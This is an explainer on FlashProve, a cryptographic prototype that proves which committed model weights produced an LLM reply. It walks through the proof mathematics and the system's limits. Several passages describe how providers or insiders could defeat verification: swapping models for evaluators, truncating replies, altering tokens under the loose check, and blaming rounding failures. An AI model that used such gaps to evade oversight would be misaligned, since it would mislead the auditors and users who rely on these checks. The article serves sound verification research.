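# FlashProve and AI accountability: proving which model produced an output

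## What is FlashProve, and what problem does it address?

Someone who asks an AI model a question over the internet has no way to check which model wrote the reply. FlashProve is a research prototype that would let the company running the model prove, with a file of cryptographic evidence, that one exact version of a model produced a given reply. Anyone can check that file on an ordinary processor, without access to the model. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published FlashProve with academic partners on 2 November 2026.

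The models in question are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, has about 400 billion weights, which anyone may download. Changing the weights makes a different version of the model, even if the name stays the same. Running a trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference.

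Few people run large models on their own machines. Most send their text to a provider, which runs the model and returns its replies. The provider may be the model's developer or a separate company that hosts other developers' models. Software reaches the provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and get a result back. The request names a model. Sometimes a routing service between the user and the provider passes each request to whichever model or host suits it, often based on price. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, likens the arrangement to a black box because the user sees the tokens that come out but not what produced them.

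A customer has only the provider's word for which model produced an answer. Judging by the quality of the answers is unreliable even when they are good, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A cheap model handles most everyday questions well, and even a good model sometimes handles one badly. Most services also pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a change in wording is weak evidence of a different model.

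### How the named model and the actual model come apart

In the most obvious case, a routing service or host charges for an expensive model, runs a cheaper one and keeps the difference. The substitute may be a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a larger model's answers, a possibility Constantin (2026) mentions in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That training makes the substitution hard to detect by reading the answers. Researchers have tried to measure how often hosts substitute models.

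Providers often do a milder version of the same thing, which is harder to call cheating. They store a model's weights with fewer digits of precision, which saves memory and makes replies cheaper to produce. For example, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team made its proofs with a public version of Llama 4 Maverick that stores each weight in 4 bits, and compared the cost with an ordinary server running the model in an 8-bit format. Both versions go by the same name, but their weights differ, so they will not always give the same answer. A customer who receives one instead of the other may have a complaint, depending on what the provider promised.

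Providers could also swap models to mislead outside evaluators, who usually test a model by sending it requests. A provider that recognises those requests could answer them with a stronger or better-behaved model than the public gets, which would make the public model look better than it is. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes this as the customer's problem in reverse, in which the evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model being served. The provider's motive would be to protect its reputation or get past a regulator, and it might accept a higher cost per reply during the test.

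In both of those cases, the provider or an intermediary deceives the user. With tampering, the provider may be the victim. An employee or someone who has broken into the server could change the tokens of a reply after the model has produced them, or change the weights so that the model itself behaves differently from then on. Either way, the reply reaches the user under the expected model's name and can read normally.

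Unannounced updates can happen without bad intent. A developer might retrain a model, or a host might change its settings, without changing the model's name. The update may be an improvement for a casual user, but it matters to anyone relying on earlier tests, because those tests examined a different set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, similarly notes that an evaluation of an original model may not hold for the modified version now running.

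### Commitment, prover and verifier

Email once had a similar weakness, and the remedy helps explain how FlashProve works. Anyone can write a bank's address in the "From" line of a message. To counter this, the bank publishes a key for its domain in a public directory, and its mail server signs each message it sends with a matching secret key. The receiving server looks up the published key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the message came through the bank's domain and nobody altered the signed parts in transit.

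FlashProve replaces the published key with a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the whole set of weights. The provider publishes it before answering any requests. The commitment binds the provider to exactly those weights without revealing them, which matters to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that keep their weights secret. FlashProve also replaces the signature with a proof of inference, a file showing that the committed weights, run on a given input, yield a given output. The prover, in practice the provider, makes the proof, and the verifier, who could be a user, an auditor or a government agency, checks it.

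Unlike an email signature, which is evidence only of who sent a message, a proof of inference also covers how the reply was computed. The bank's server will sign whatever text it has to send. If AI providers only signed their replies, a dishonest one could run the cheap model and sign the result as the expensive model's work, and the signature would still be valid. With a proof of inference, a provider that has swapped in another model cannot make a valid proof for the reply under the original commitment, unless the committed weights would have given the same reply.

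This is why the proof is useful to someone who does not trust the provider, and also why it takes far more computation than a signature. In Anthropic's tests, producing the proof took about 70 to 95 times as much processor time as producing the reply. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a computation correctly. It can be checked without any back-and-forth between the two sides, and it can keep chosen inputs secret, in this case the model's weights.

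### The release and its status

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team led the work, and the post announcing it lists eight people. Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain are at Anthropic, while Rahul Dalal and Ben Mayer joined through the company's fellowship programmes. Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg are at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, and Miranda Christ is at MIT. Chiesa also holds a position at StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. That work is related to FlashProve, which, as Razzaq notes, uses the same family of proofs that networks such as Starknet use to show that they have processed transactions correctly. FlashProve now applies these proofs to a computation the size of a large language model.

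The team released a technical report, the program that makes proofs, two programs that check them, a specification of the protocol and a set of formal proofs about it. One checker, written in C++, is fast and meant for everyday use. The other is slow and serves as a reference. The team wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments line by line, and also used Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties. It did this partly because Claude helped build the system and, according to Constantin, Anthropic thinks Claude's design choices can be hard to audit by reading.

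The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Pogorelec writes that Anthropic does not promise that the three match. A person still has to read the Lean statements to check that they describe the right thing, and the program that makes the proofs has not been formally checked.

The code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The release does not include a model, so anyone who wants to repeat the tests has to download the Llama 4 Maverick weights separately, under Meta's own licence.

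Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", which seems fair. Anthropic does not maintain the code repository, and no laboratory has announced plans to deploy FlashProve. The tool also depends on the provider's cooperation, as 智东西 points out. The provider supplies both the commitment and the proofs, so a suspicious customer cannot use FlashProve to check a company that declines to take part. The same article relays an X user's question about who would want to pay for proofs at this price. Probably nobody would for an ordinary chat, but the case for paying is stronger where misidentifying the model would have serious consequences, or where a provider has something of its own to protect.

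### Origins in Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic's public interest in the idea began with the second of those reasons. The company keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it promised to choose one to three "moonshot" security projects by the start of April. Its open-ended list of candidates included a mock high-security research environment and a study of confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted while working on it. Provable inference was not on the list.

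Anthropic published the goal on 2 April, when it announced the two projects it had chosen, and the wording is preserved in *Previous goals*, its archive of finished and changed commitments. The company committed to building a prototype of provable inference by 30 September. It defined provable inference as a way of "signing" a model's outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. Its stated concern was that very sophisticated attackers might get into its systems and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends. The goal does not mention cheating hosts or overcharged customers.

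In May more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on verifying AI development, which the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted alongside a major computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running got considerable attention there because it looked both technically feasible and commercially useful. The summary quotes Anthropic's goal as an example of a developer wanting such a check for its own reasons, in this case to protect against insiders and tampering. Companies are more likely to adopt a safeguard they want for themselves than one that only outsiders ask for.

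On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had met the goal by building a prototype that checks that outputs from production inference, the live running of its models, come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all of its internal token traffic, which had already revealed one very rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the work "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because, it says, there are several ways to be confident that nobody has interfered with a stream of tokens, and the old name suggests too narrow an approach.

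Two weeks later FlashProve came out under the older name. Treating it as the prototype from the roadmap would be a mistake, because the October update does not mention FlashProve by name and the descriptions do not match well. The internal system runs on Anthropic's live traffic, while the published tests of FlashProve used a Meta model and proofs that take too much computation to make for every reply. The two probably serve different needs. Signatures may be enough for a company that is guarding its own servers and decides to trust some of its own equipment, but an outsider who does not trust the company needs something closer to FlashProve.

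### Three people who might use a proof

The outsiders want to know different things. An incident investigator needs to know whether a particular version of a model produced a particular output. For example, a model may have given dangerous instructions, and the provider may claim that the text came from another model or that someone altered it. Incident investigation is not among the four uses that Razzaq reports from Anthropic's post, although two of them, tracing where a text came from and detecting server tampering, are close to it.

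An auditor tests a model and publishes or certifies the result. The UK AI Security Institute does this for the government, and groups such as METR and Apollo do it independently. The auditor needs to know whether the public is now getting the model it tested. A single proof on the day of the test would not be enough, since the weights could change the following week.

A regulator asks whether a provider is running only the models it is allowed to run. The other two uses on Anthropic's list both address this question. One is enforcing a rule that providers may serve only approved models. The other is confirming that a provider's chips are running inference rather than training new models, which would matter if governments ever limited the pace of AI development. Constantin connects this to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". The regulator's question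 is the most demanding of the three because an investigator needs only a proof of one disputed reply, while a regulator needs some assurance about everything the chips are doing, including work for which nobody has offered a proof.

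## How does a FlashProve proof work?

Making a proof takes two phases. In the offline phase, which happens once for each version of a model, the provider turns the weights into a commitment and publishes it. In the online phase, the provider takes one reply and proves that the committed weights produce it.

智东西 gives the fullest account of these steps. Offline, the provider encodes the weights as a longer list with built-in redundancy and computes the commitment from that list. For Llama 4 Maverick, the provider keeps about 2.15 GB of files from this phase. Each client downloads the commitment, an offline proof and a linking proof once, roughly 6 MB in total, and reuses them for later requests.

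In the online phase, the provider runs the model on the input and records all the intermediate results in a list called the trace. Most of these results come from multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. Others come from rounding or from non-linear steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The provider then makes a proof that the trace follows the model's published rules from input to output and uses the committed weights. The user gives the commitment, input, output and proof to a checking program, which runs on an ordinary processor and accepts or rejects the proof.

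The rules must give one exact answer, but ordinary AI servers do not guarantee one. They use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the results then depend on details such as the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that one changed token alters every token after it. FlashProve therefore proves the computation of an integer model, a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic and replaces the non-linear steps with fixed tables.

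In the same month, Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai published Sable, a separate system with much the same aim. Its protocol differs from FlashProve's, but both belong to the same family of proofs, and Solberg explains the mathematics in detail.

### Completeness, soundness, zero knowledge and succinctness

The letters of zkSNARK stand for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Anthropic's technical report lists four properties that such a system should have.

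Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted, though designers may allow a tiny rate of failure. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a follow-up proposal by an independent researcher with no role in Anthropic's project, limits failures to one in 2^20 replies, or about one in a million. If the hidden intermediate values determine whether the provider can make a proof, a missing proof leaks information about them. In FlashProve, completeness applies to the integer model, so an honest provider that serves the floating-point version may be unable to prove a reply on which the two versions differ.

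Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. The word "argument" means that this holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually have weights that fit the commitment and a trace that fits the reply, because the mere existence of such numbers is not enough. Anthropic's tests aimed for 128-bit security, so a dishonest prover would need around 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number.

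Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers test this with an imaginary program called a simulator, which has no access to the weights. If a simulator could produce files that nobody can tell apart from real proofs, a real proof cannot contain anything useful about the weights. The simulator's one advantage over a real prover is that it knows the verifier's random choices in advance.

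Succinctness means that the proof is small and checking it takes far less computation than running the model. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, while the tested model's weights are about 232 GB, roughly 12,000 times as large. Other designs shrink proofs further through recursion, which means proving that an earlier proof passed its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a version of the DeepSeek model and gets proofs of constant size.

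### Catching a false calculation with random numbers

Soundness and succinctness seem to conflict, because the verifier has to detect any false step without repeating the work. Random checks make this possible, and a small matrix product shows how. Let A hold the numbers for two tokens, one token per row, and let B hold four weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Each entry of the product C = AB comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. The top-left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

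Suppose the prover claims to have computed C. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but that would save nothing. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper way. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. If C really is AB, the two must agree. With r = (1, 2):

- Br = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
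- A(Br) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

Suppose the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The second number in Cr becomes 43 + 102 = 145, which does not match 143, so the verifier rejects the claim.

| Claimed C | r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[19, 22], [43, 50]] (true) | (1, 2) | (63, 143) | (63, 143) | accept |
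| [[19, 22], [43, 51]] (false) | (1, 2) | (63, 143) | (63, 145) | reject |
| [[19, 22], [45, 49]] (false) | (1, 2) | (63, 143) | (63, 143) | accept, wrongly |
| [[19, 22], [45, 49]] (false) | (1, 3) | (85, 193) | (85, 192) | reject |

The third row shows a successful cheat. The prover has raised one entry by 2 and lowered its neighbour by 1, and the errors cancel when r = (1, 2) but not when r = (1, 3). A prover can arrange such a cancellation only by knowing r in advance, so the prover must fix C before the verifier picks r.

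If r is random, a wrong C is very unlikely to pass the check. If a row of C contains errors d₁, d₂ and so on, the check misses them only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … = 0. For any nonzero error, whatever the other random numbers are, exactly one value of the random number multiplying it makes the sum zero. If each random number has p equally likely values, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in p.

Proof systems work in a finite field, a number system that runs from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and then wraps round like a clock. They make p very large. Solberg reports that FlashProve uses the Goldilocks field, in which p is 2^64 − 2^32 + 1, or about 18 quintillion.

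The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 75 million.

Two different whole numbers can wrap round to the same value, so a prover could use a false result that wraps round to the right one. Sable guards against this by also proving limits on the size of the numbers. These limits are tight because Sable's field has only about 2^31 elements, and a single sum in the model can reach 2^29. A 64-bit field like FlashProve's leaves more room.

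### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check works only if the verifier can see all three matrices. A customer of a closed model cannot see B, which holds the weights, and usually cannot see A or C either, because they are intermediate results. Sable checks its matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. The protocol replaces a claim about a long sum with a claim about a single random point.

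The number 143 in the example came from a short sum, 3×17 + 4×23. To prove it, the prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line a(x) = 3 + x gives 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The line b(x) = 17 + 6x gives 17 and 23 at the same points. The claim is now that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 143, and the two sides proceed as follows:

1. The prover multiplies the lines together and sends the result, s(x) = 51 + 35x + 6x².
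2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 51 + 92 = 143.
3. The verifier picks a random value of x, say 5, and works out s(5) = 376.
4. The verifier obtains a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 47, and checks that 8 × 47 = 376.

Suppose the prover had claimed 145. To get past step 2, the prover would have to send a different formula, such as 51 + 35x + 8x². At x = 5 this gives 426, which does not match 8 × 47 = 376. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so the chance that the false claim goes undetected is at most 2 in p.

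Real sums have thousands of terms. The prover numbers the terms in binary, and each round handles one digit. The prover sends a short formula with that digit left open, and the verifier replaces the digit with a random number, which halves the number of terms. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, and the total chance that a false sum escapes detection is at most 26 in p. In a 64-bit field that is about 1 in 2^59, far short of the 128-bit target, so a system using such a field has to draw its random numbers from a larger one or repeat its checks.

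Sable links these steps into a chain that runs backwards through the model. The verifier knows the output, so the chain begins with a claim about it. Each sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's results into claims about that layer's weights and inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's results, and the chain continues until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier also knows.

### Rounding and other non-linear steps

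Sumcheck suits multiplication and addition, but a model also has to round its numbers to keep them from growing. Suppose the rules require it to divide 143 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number. The quotient is about 8.94, so the result should be 9.

Sable proves this without any division. The prover adds half of 16 to 143, subtracts 16 times the claimed result, and shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. For a claim of 9, the remainder is 143 + 8 − 144 = 7, which passes. Claims of 8 and 10 would fail because they would leave 23 and −9.

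The prover shows that a number lies in the permitted range by showing that it appears in a public table of permitted numbers. The same method works for functions with no simple formula in whole numbers, such as the exponential function inside softmax. For these, the table lists each possible input with its correctly rounded output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair from the trace is in the table.

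A single reply can require hundreds of billions of these lookups, so Sable checks them in bulk with a method called LogUp. Suppose the prover looked up 7, 7 and 3. The verifier picks a random number Z and compares two sums of fractions:

- from the trace: 1/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 3)
- from the table: 2/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 3)

The prover supplies the counts on the table side, here two 7s and one 3. If the prover had put 23 in the trace, the trace side would contain 1/(Z − 23). The table has no 23, so no set of counts could make the sums agree for more than a few values of Z.

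### How the commitment fixes the weights

The checks on matrix products leave claims such as b(5) = 47 unverified, where b depends on the secret weights. The verifier cannot compute this value and should not simply trust the prover, so it uses the commitment to check the claim. According to Solberg, FlashProve combines a Reed–Solomon code with a hash tree for this.

A Reed–Solomon code spreads each weight across a longer list of numbers. For example, the weights 5 and 7 become the formula 5 + 7x, whose values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 12, 19 and 26. Those four numbers are the encoded weights. If the provider later changes the 7 to an 8, the list becomes 5, 13, 21 and 29, so three of the four numbers change. Because even a small change to the weights alters much of the list, a verifier who checks a few random positions has a good chance of finding a difference.

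The provider then commits to the list using a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same string. The provider hashes each piece of the list, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one or a few hashes remain. These top hashes commit the provider to the entire list. To reveal one piece, the provider shows it with the neighbouring hashes along the path to the top, and the verifier recomputes that path. For a list of a billion pieces, each path needs only about 30 hashes.

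The prover's values must also fit the encoded list, which the verifier checks at random positions. FlashProve-Next shows roughly how many checks are needed. In Song's design, each check has at least a 7 in 16 chance of exposing a bad list, so the chance that 128 checks all miss it is at most (9/16)^128, or about 1 in 2^106.

Every piece the prover reveals carries some information about the weights, and Sable does nothing to hide that information. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would let someone reconstruct every weight, so Sable as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

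FlashProve uses a hiding commitment instead. The usual way to build one is to mix random numbers into the list before hashing it, so that a limited number of revealed pieces look random. This would explain why FlashProve's commitment has a maximum lifetime, which Solberg puts at 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, close to the roughly 16 million that Razzaq reports. After that, the provider would need a new commitment. Song's design aims to remove the limit.

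### Turning the exchange into a file

So far, the prover and the verifier have exchanged messages, with the verifier picking random numbers at each step. This would be awkward in practice because the provider would have to repeat the exchange with everyone who wanted to check a reply, including an auditor who arrived a year later.

The third row of the matrix table shows why the prover cannot be free to choose the random numbers. A prover who knows in advance that r will be (1, 2) can prepare a false C that passes. The Fiat-Shamir method, from 1986, solves this problem. The prover computes each random number by hashing the statement and everything sent up to that point, and the verifier later repeats the hashing to confirm it. If the prover changes C to suit a particular r, the hash changes, and so does r. The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge can produce convincing files without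 the weights because the definition lets it set the hash results in advance.

A cheating prover can still make many attempts in private and publish only one that works. According to Solberg, making Q hash computations raises the chance of success by a factor of at most Q. Sable's error is 1 in 2^103 before any retries, so a prover who made 2^60 attempts, around a billion billion, would have about a 1 in 2^43 chance of success.

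The conversation is called an interactive oracle proof. The "oracles" are messages too long for the verifier to read in full, such as the encoded weights, so the verifier samples them instead. The hash tree replaces the long messages and the Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's choices, so the conversion needs only one cryptographic tool, a hash function.

Razzaq reports that this is why Anthropic expects FlashProve to resist quantum computers. Many earlier proof systems rely on elliptic curves. One is zkLLM, a proof system for language models, which Solberg compares with Sable. Elliptic-curve systems are secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

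Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a good hash function. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, cuts a search through 2^256 possibilities to about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to carry out. Researchers expect these hash functions to withstand quantum computers because they have found no better attack, but nobody has proved them secure even against ordinary computers. Hash-based proofs also tend to be larger, and FlashProve's 19 MB is large for a proof attached to a reply of a few hundred words.

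### Proving only the experts that ran

These methods would work for any model in principle. Making them practical for a model with 400 billion weights required three engineering choices about the model's structure, the GPU's memory and the timing of the proof.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router that picks one of them to handle each token. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that handles every token. As a result, each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights.

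FlashProve's trace includes only the experts that ran and the router's choices. The proving work therefore grows with the 17 billion weights in use rather than the full 400 billion, although the commitment still covers every weight.

To make this saving safely, FlashProve must also check that the router chose correctly. All 128 experts are part of the committed model, so without this check a provider could send a token to the wrong expert, perhaps one that gives a more convenient answer, and every weight used would still match the commitment.

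For a router that picks one expert, the prover must show that the chosen expert's score is at least as high as each of the other 127 scores. It can subtract each of the other scores from the winning one and use a table lookup to show that the result is never negative. The rules also need a way to break ties, or the prover could choose between equal scores. In Sable, the lower-numbered expert wins.

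Comparisons like these can also check the reply itself. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest score. Sable proves that the chosen token has the highest score by comparing its score with that of every other token in the model's vocabulary. For one of its test models, this takes about 152,000 comparisons per token of the reply.

### Streaming the weights through one GPU

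The version of Maverick that Anthropic tested has about 232 GB of weights, but the GPU used in the test has 80 GB of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper, and loads them into the GPU one segment at a time. One GPU and about 290 GB of main memory are enough.

The trace is also a problem because it can be larger than the model. Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, on a model with about 32 billion weights. The Fiat–Shamir method makes a trace this size harder to manage because the random numbers depend on hashes of the trace. The prover has to finish the trace and commit to it before learning where it will be checked, and then needs the details of every layer again.

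Sable goes through the model twice. On the first pass, the prover commits to each layer's results and discards them. On the second pass, it recomputes and proves the results layer by layer. This takes extra computation, but only one layer's results need to be in memory at a time. 智东西 reports that FlashProve also splits its trace into segments.

### Batching requests after the replies are sent

FlashProve proves requests in batches because loading hundreds of gigabytes of weights to prove a single reply would waste most of the effort. A batch can hold up to 64 requests, although most published figures come from batches of 24. The GPU works on parts of several proofs at once, and the whole batch shares the data used to check the weights against the commitment.

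Batching suits a mixture-of-experts model particularly well. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each has 24,576 tokens to divide among 128 experts, an average of 192 per expert in each layer. Once an expert's weights are loaded, the GPU can use them for all of that expert's tokens. In Anthropic's tests, moving from single requests to batches of 24 raised the proving rate about sixfold.

The provider has to wait for enough requests to fill a batch, and proving takes far longer than answering, so FlashProve uses post-hoc proving. The provider returns the reply immediately and keeps a record of the request. Later, separate hardware reruns the calculation from that record and makes the proof.

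Waiting until the reply is complete also makes the calculation easier to run in parallel. A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but by the time the provider proves the reply, all the tokens are known, so the prover can process every position at once. AI servers process a user's prompt the same way, in a step called prefill.

FlashProve can expose tampering with an answer but not prevent it, because the proof arrives after the reply. By the time the check fails, the user may already have acted on the answer, and any secrets in the reply will already have leaked.

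### What stays hidden and what does not

FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values in the trace and the router's choice of experts. The choice of experts is secret because, like the intermediate values, it depends on the weights. Someone who saw which expert handled each token over millions of requests could learn a good deal about how the router sorts text.

Batching makes this secrecy harder to maintain, because one batch may contain requests from different customers. In Sable, anyone who checks a batch can see some of the values from every request in it, so Solberg warns against mixing customers. FlashProve gives each request its own proof, which is meant to keep customers' data separate, but the formal proof of zero knowledge covers only requests proved one at a time.

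The model's architecture is public, because the verifier needs to know the number and size of the layers and the number of experts to know which calculation to check. This isn't a problem for Meta, which has already published Maverick's design, but the developer of a closed model might regard the same details as a trade secret. Song's proposal is partly an attempt to hide them.

The verifier also sees the prompt and the reply. A customer checking an answer already has both, except for anything the provider added. Many providers put their own instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's text, and some models write out private reasoning before they answer. The system prompt and the reasoning are part of the input to the later tokens. FlashProve cannot hide either, according to Song, so a provider would have to show them to the verifier to prove such a reply. If an outside auditor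 does the checking, the auditor must see the customer's text too.

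## What does a valid proof establish, and what does it leave out?

In Anthropic's main test, a valid proof established that the committed integer model, given a specific input of up to 1,024 tokens, scores a specific token highest at the next position. This is a much narrower claim than that the model wrote a particular reply.

The claim also refers to a commitment, which serves as the model's fingerprint, rather than to a product name. A customer who wants to know whether a reply came from Llama 4 Maverick needs some reason to believe that the fingerprint belongs to that model. With Sable, as Solberg notes, anyone can compute the fingerprint from a model's public weights and compare. A hiding commitment such as FlashProve's normally includes random numbers that only the provider knows, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation and would need someone they trust to confirm which model the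 fingerprint belongs to.

### One token or the whole reply

According to 智东西, each proof in the main test checked only the first token after the prompt. If a reply begins "Boil the eggs for", such a proof covers only "Boil" and would still be valid if someone rewrote everything after it.

One token is also weak evidence about which model ran, because many models would begin an answer with the same word. A host could send a cheaper model's reply, then run the committed model and make a genuine proof for the first word, "Boil".

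Anthropic's team therefore ran a separate test in which each proof checked every token of the reply, and found no measurable difference in proving time. This is not very surprising, because the prover works through every position of the finished text anyway. In Anthropic's test, the prover checked about 39 reply tokens per second, or about 110 tokens per second counting the prompts. If the proving time was the same, each request had a reply of roughly 360 tokens.

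The whole-reply check applies what Solberg calls "a looser criterion than greedy choice" to each token. This makes sense for replies from an ordinary server, which will contain some tokens that the integer model ranks second, but it also lets a dishonest provider change some tokens and still pass. If the test accepts two tokens at each of 20 positions, about a million versions of those 20 tokens would pass. Most of them would probably read badly or differ very little, but a few might change the meaning, for example by replacing "usually" with "always".

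Even the whole-reply check does not show that the reply is complete. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. For example, "Take two tablets a day, but never with alcohol" could lose its second half and still pass. Sable prevents this by requiring every reply to end with the model's stop token, which marks the end, or to reach an agreed maximum length. A FlashProve user could get a similar assurance by asking for a proof that the stop token was the model's top choice after the last visible word.

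### Replies that involve chance

The main test also assumes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Most services sample at random, so some tokens in a reply are not the most likely ones, even when the provider ran the model it claimed to run.

If the top token had a 90% chance of being selected at every position, a sampled reply of 100 tokens would consist entirely of top tokens about once in 38,000 tries. A provider that samples could therefore almost never prove a whole reply under the strict test. The looser test does not check whether the provider sampled fairly.

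Sable shows how a proof could cover sampling. The user sends a random number with the request. The provider hashes it together with the commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings, and the result determines every random choice in the reply. This lets the checker repeat those choices and prevents the provider from picking them. A provider could still refuse requests until it gets a number it likes, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

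FlashProve has no equivalent. To get exact proofs, a provider would have to turn sampling off, and its chatbot would then give the same answer whenever someone asked an identically worded question.

### The 1,024-token window

A window of 1,024 tokens holds roughly 750 words of English, and the prompt, any system prompt and the reply must all fit in it. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, according to 智东西.

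A provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a long conversation into pieces, because each token a model generates depends on all the tokens before it. A proof about the last 1,024 tokens alone would establish how the model continues that fragment, which may differ from how it continued the full conversation.

Raising the limit takes much more computation because of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Attention is a small part of the proving work at 1,024 tokens, but about half of it in Sable at 16,384 tokens, the most Sable can handle. The limit is therefore probably a matter of computation and engineering rather than a fundamental barrier, but for now it rules out most work on long documents and most of what AI agents do.

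### Seven minutes or eight

The mismatch between integer and floating-point arithmetic is harder to deal with. Anthropic illustrates it with a question about how long to boil eggs. The floating-point model outputs 7 minutes and the integer model outputs 8, even though nobody has swapped the model or tampered with the reply.

The two numbers presumably had almost equal scores, and a small difference in rounding changed which one was picked. Sable, for example, rounds its final scores to the nearest 1/256. If "7" scored 15.001 and "8" scored 15.000, both would round to 15, and Sable would break the tie by picking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary.

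Anthropic measured how often this happens on two sets of text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit floating-point model ranked different next tokens highest at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in the other. At those rates, a provider that honestly served the 16-bit model with greedy decoding could not prove the first token in between 1 in 15 and 1 in 11 of its replies.

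The longer a reply is, the more likely it is to contain a mismatch. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, only about 1 in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Real replies would probably match more often, because a model's next-word predictions are usually more certain in its own writing than in someone else's article. But even at 1% per token, nearly two-thirds of 100-token replies would contain a mismatch.

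Rounding will sometimes leave an honest provider unable to prove its own reply. A missing proof is therefore not enough to show that a provider cheated, and a provider that did cheat can blame rounding. Someone with many replies could compare the failure rate with the expected one, but that does not help with a single disputed reply. Failures also leak information about the model's hidden values, and Song argues that this happens at any failure rate above zero.

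One solution is to serve the integer model, so that the reply and the proof come from the same calculation, but the provider would then have to accept any loss of quality. Solberg measured this loss for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with two common ways of storing the model in 8 bits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Same next token as the 16-bit version | MMLU | GSM8K |
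|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The loss on these tests is small, and many customers might accept it. The table also shows that ordinary 8-bit versions, which providers already serve, disagree with the 16-bit version at about 5% of positions. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from storing numbers with less precision, which is common practice and has little to do with proofs. Solberg says Anthropic ran no comparable task tests on FlashProve's integer model, so nobody knows how much quality its users would lose.

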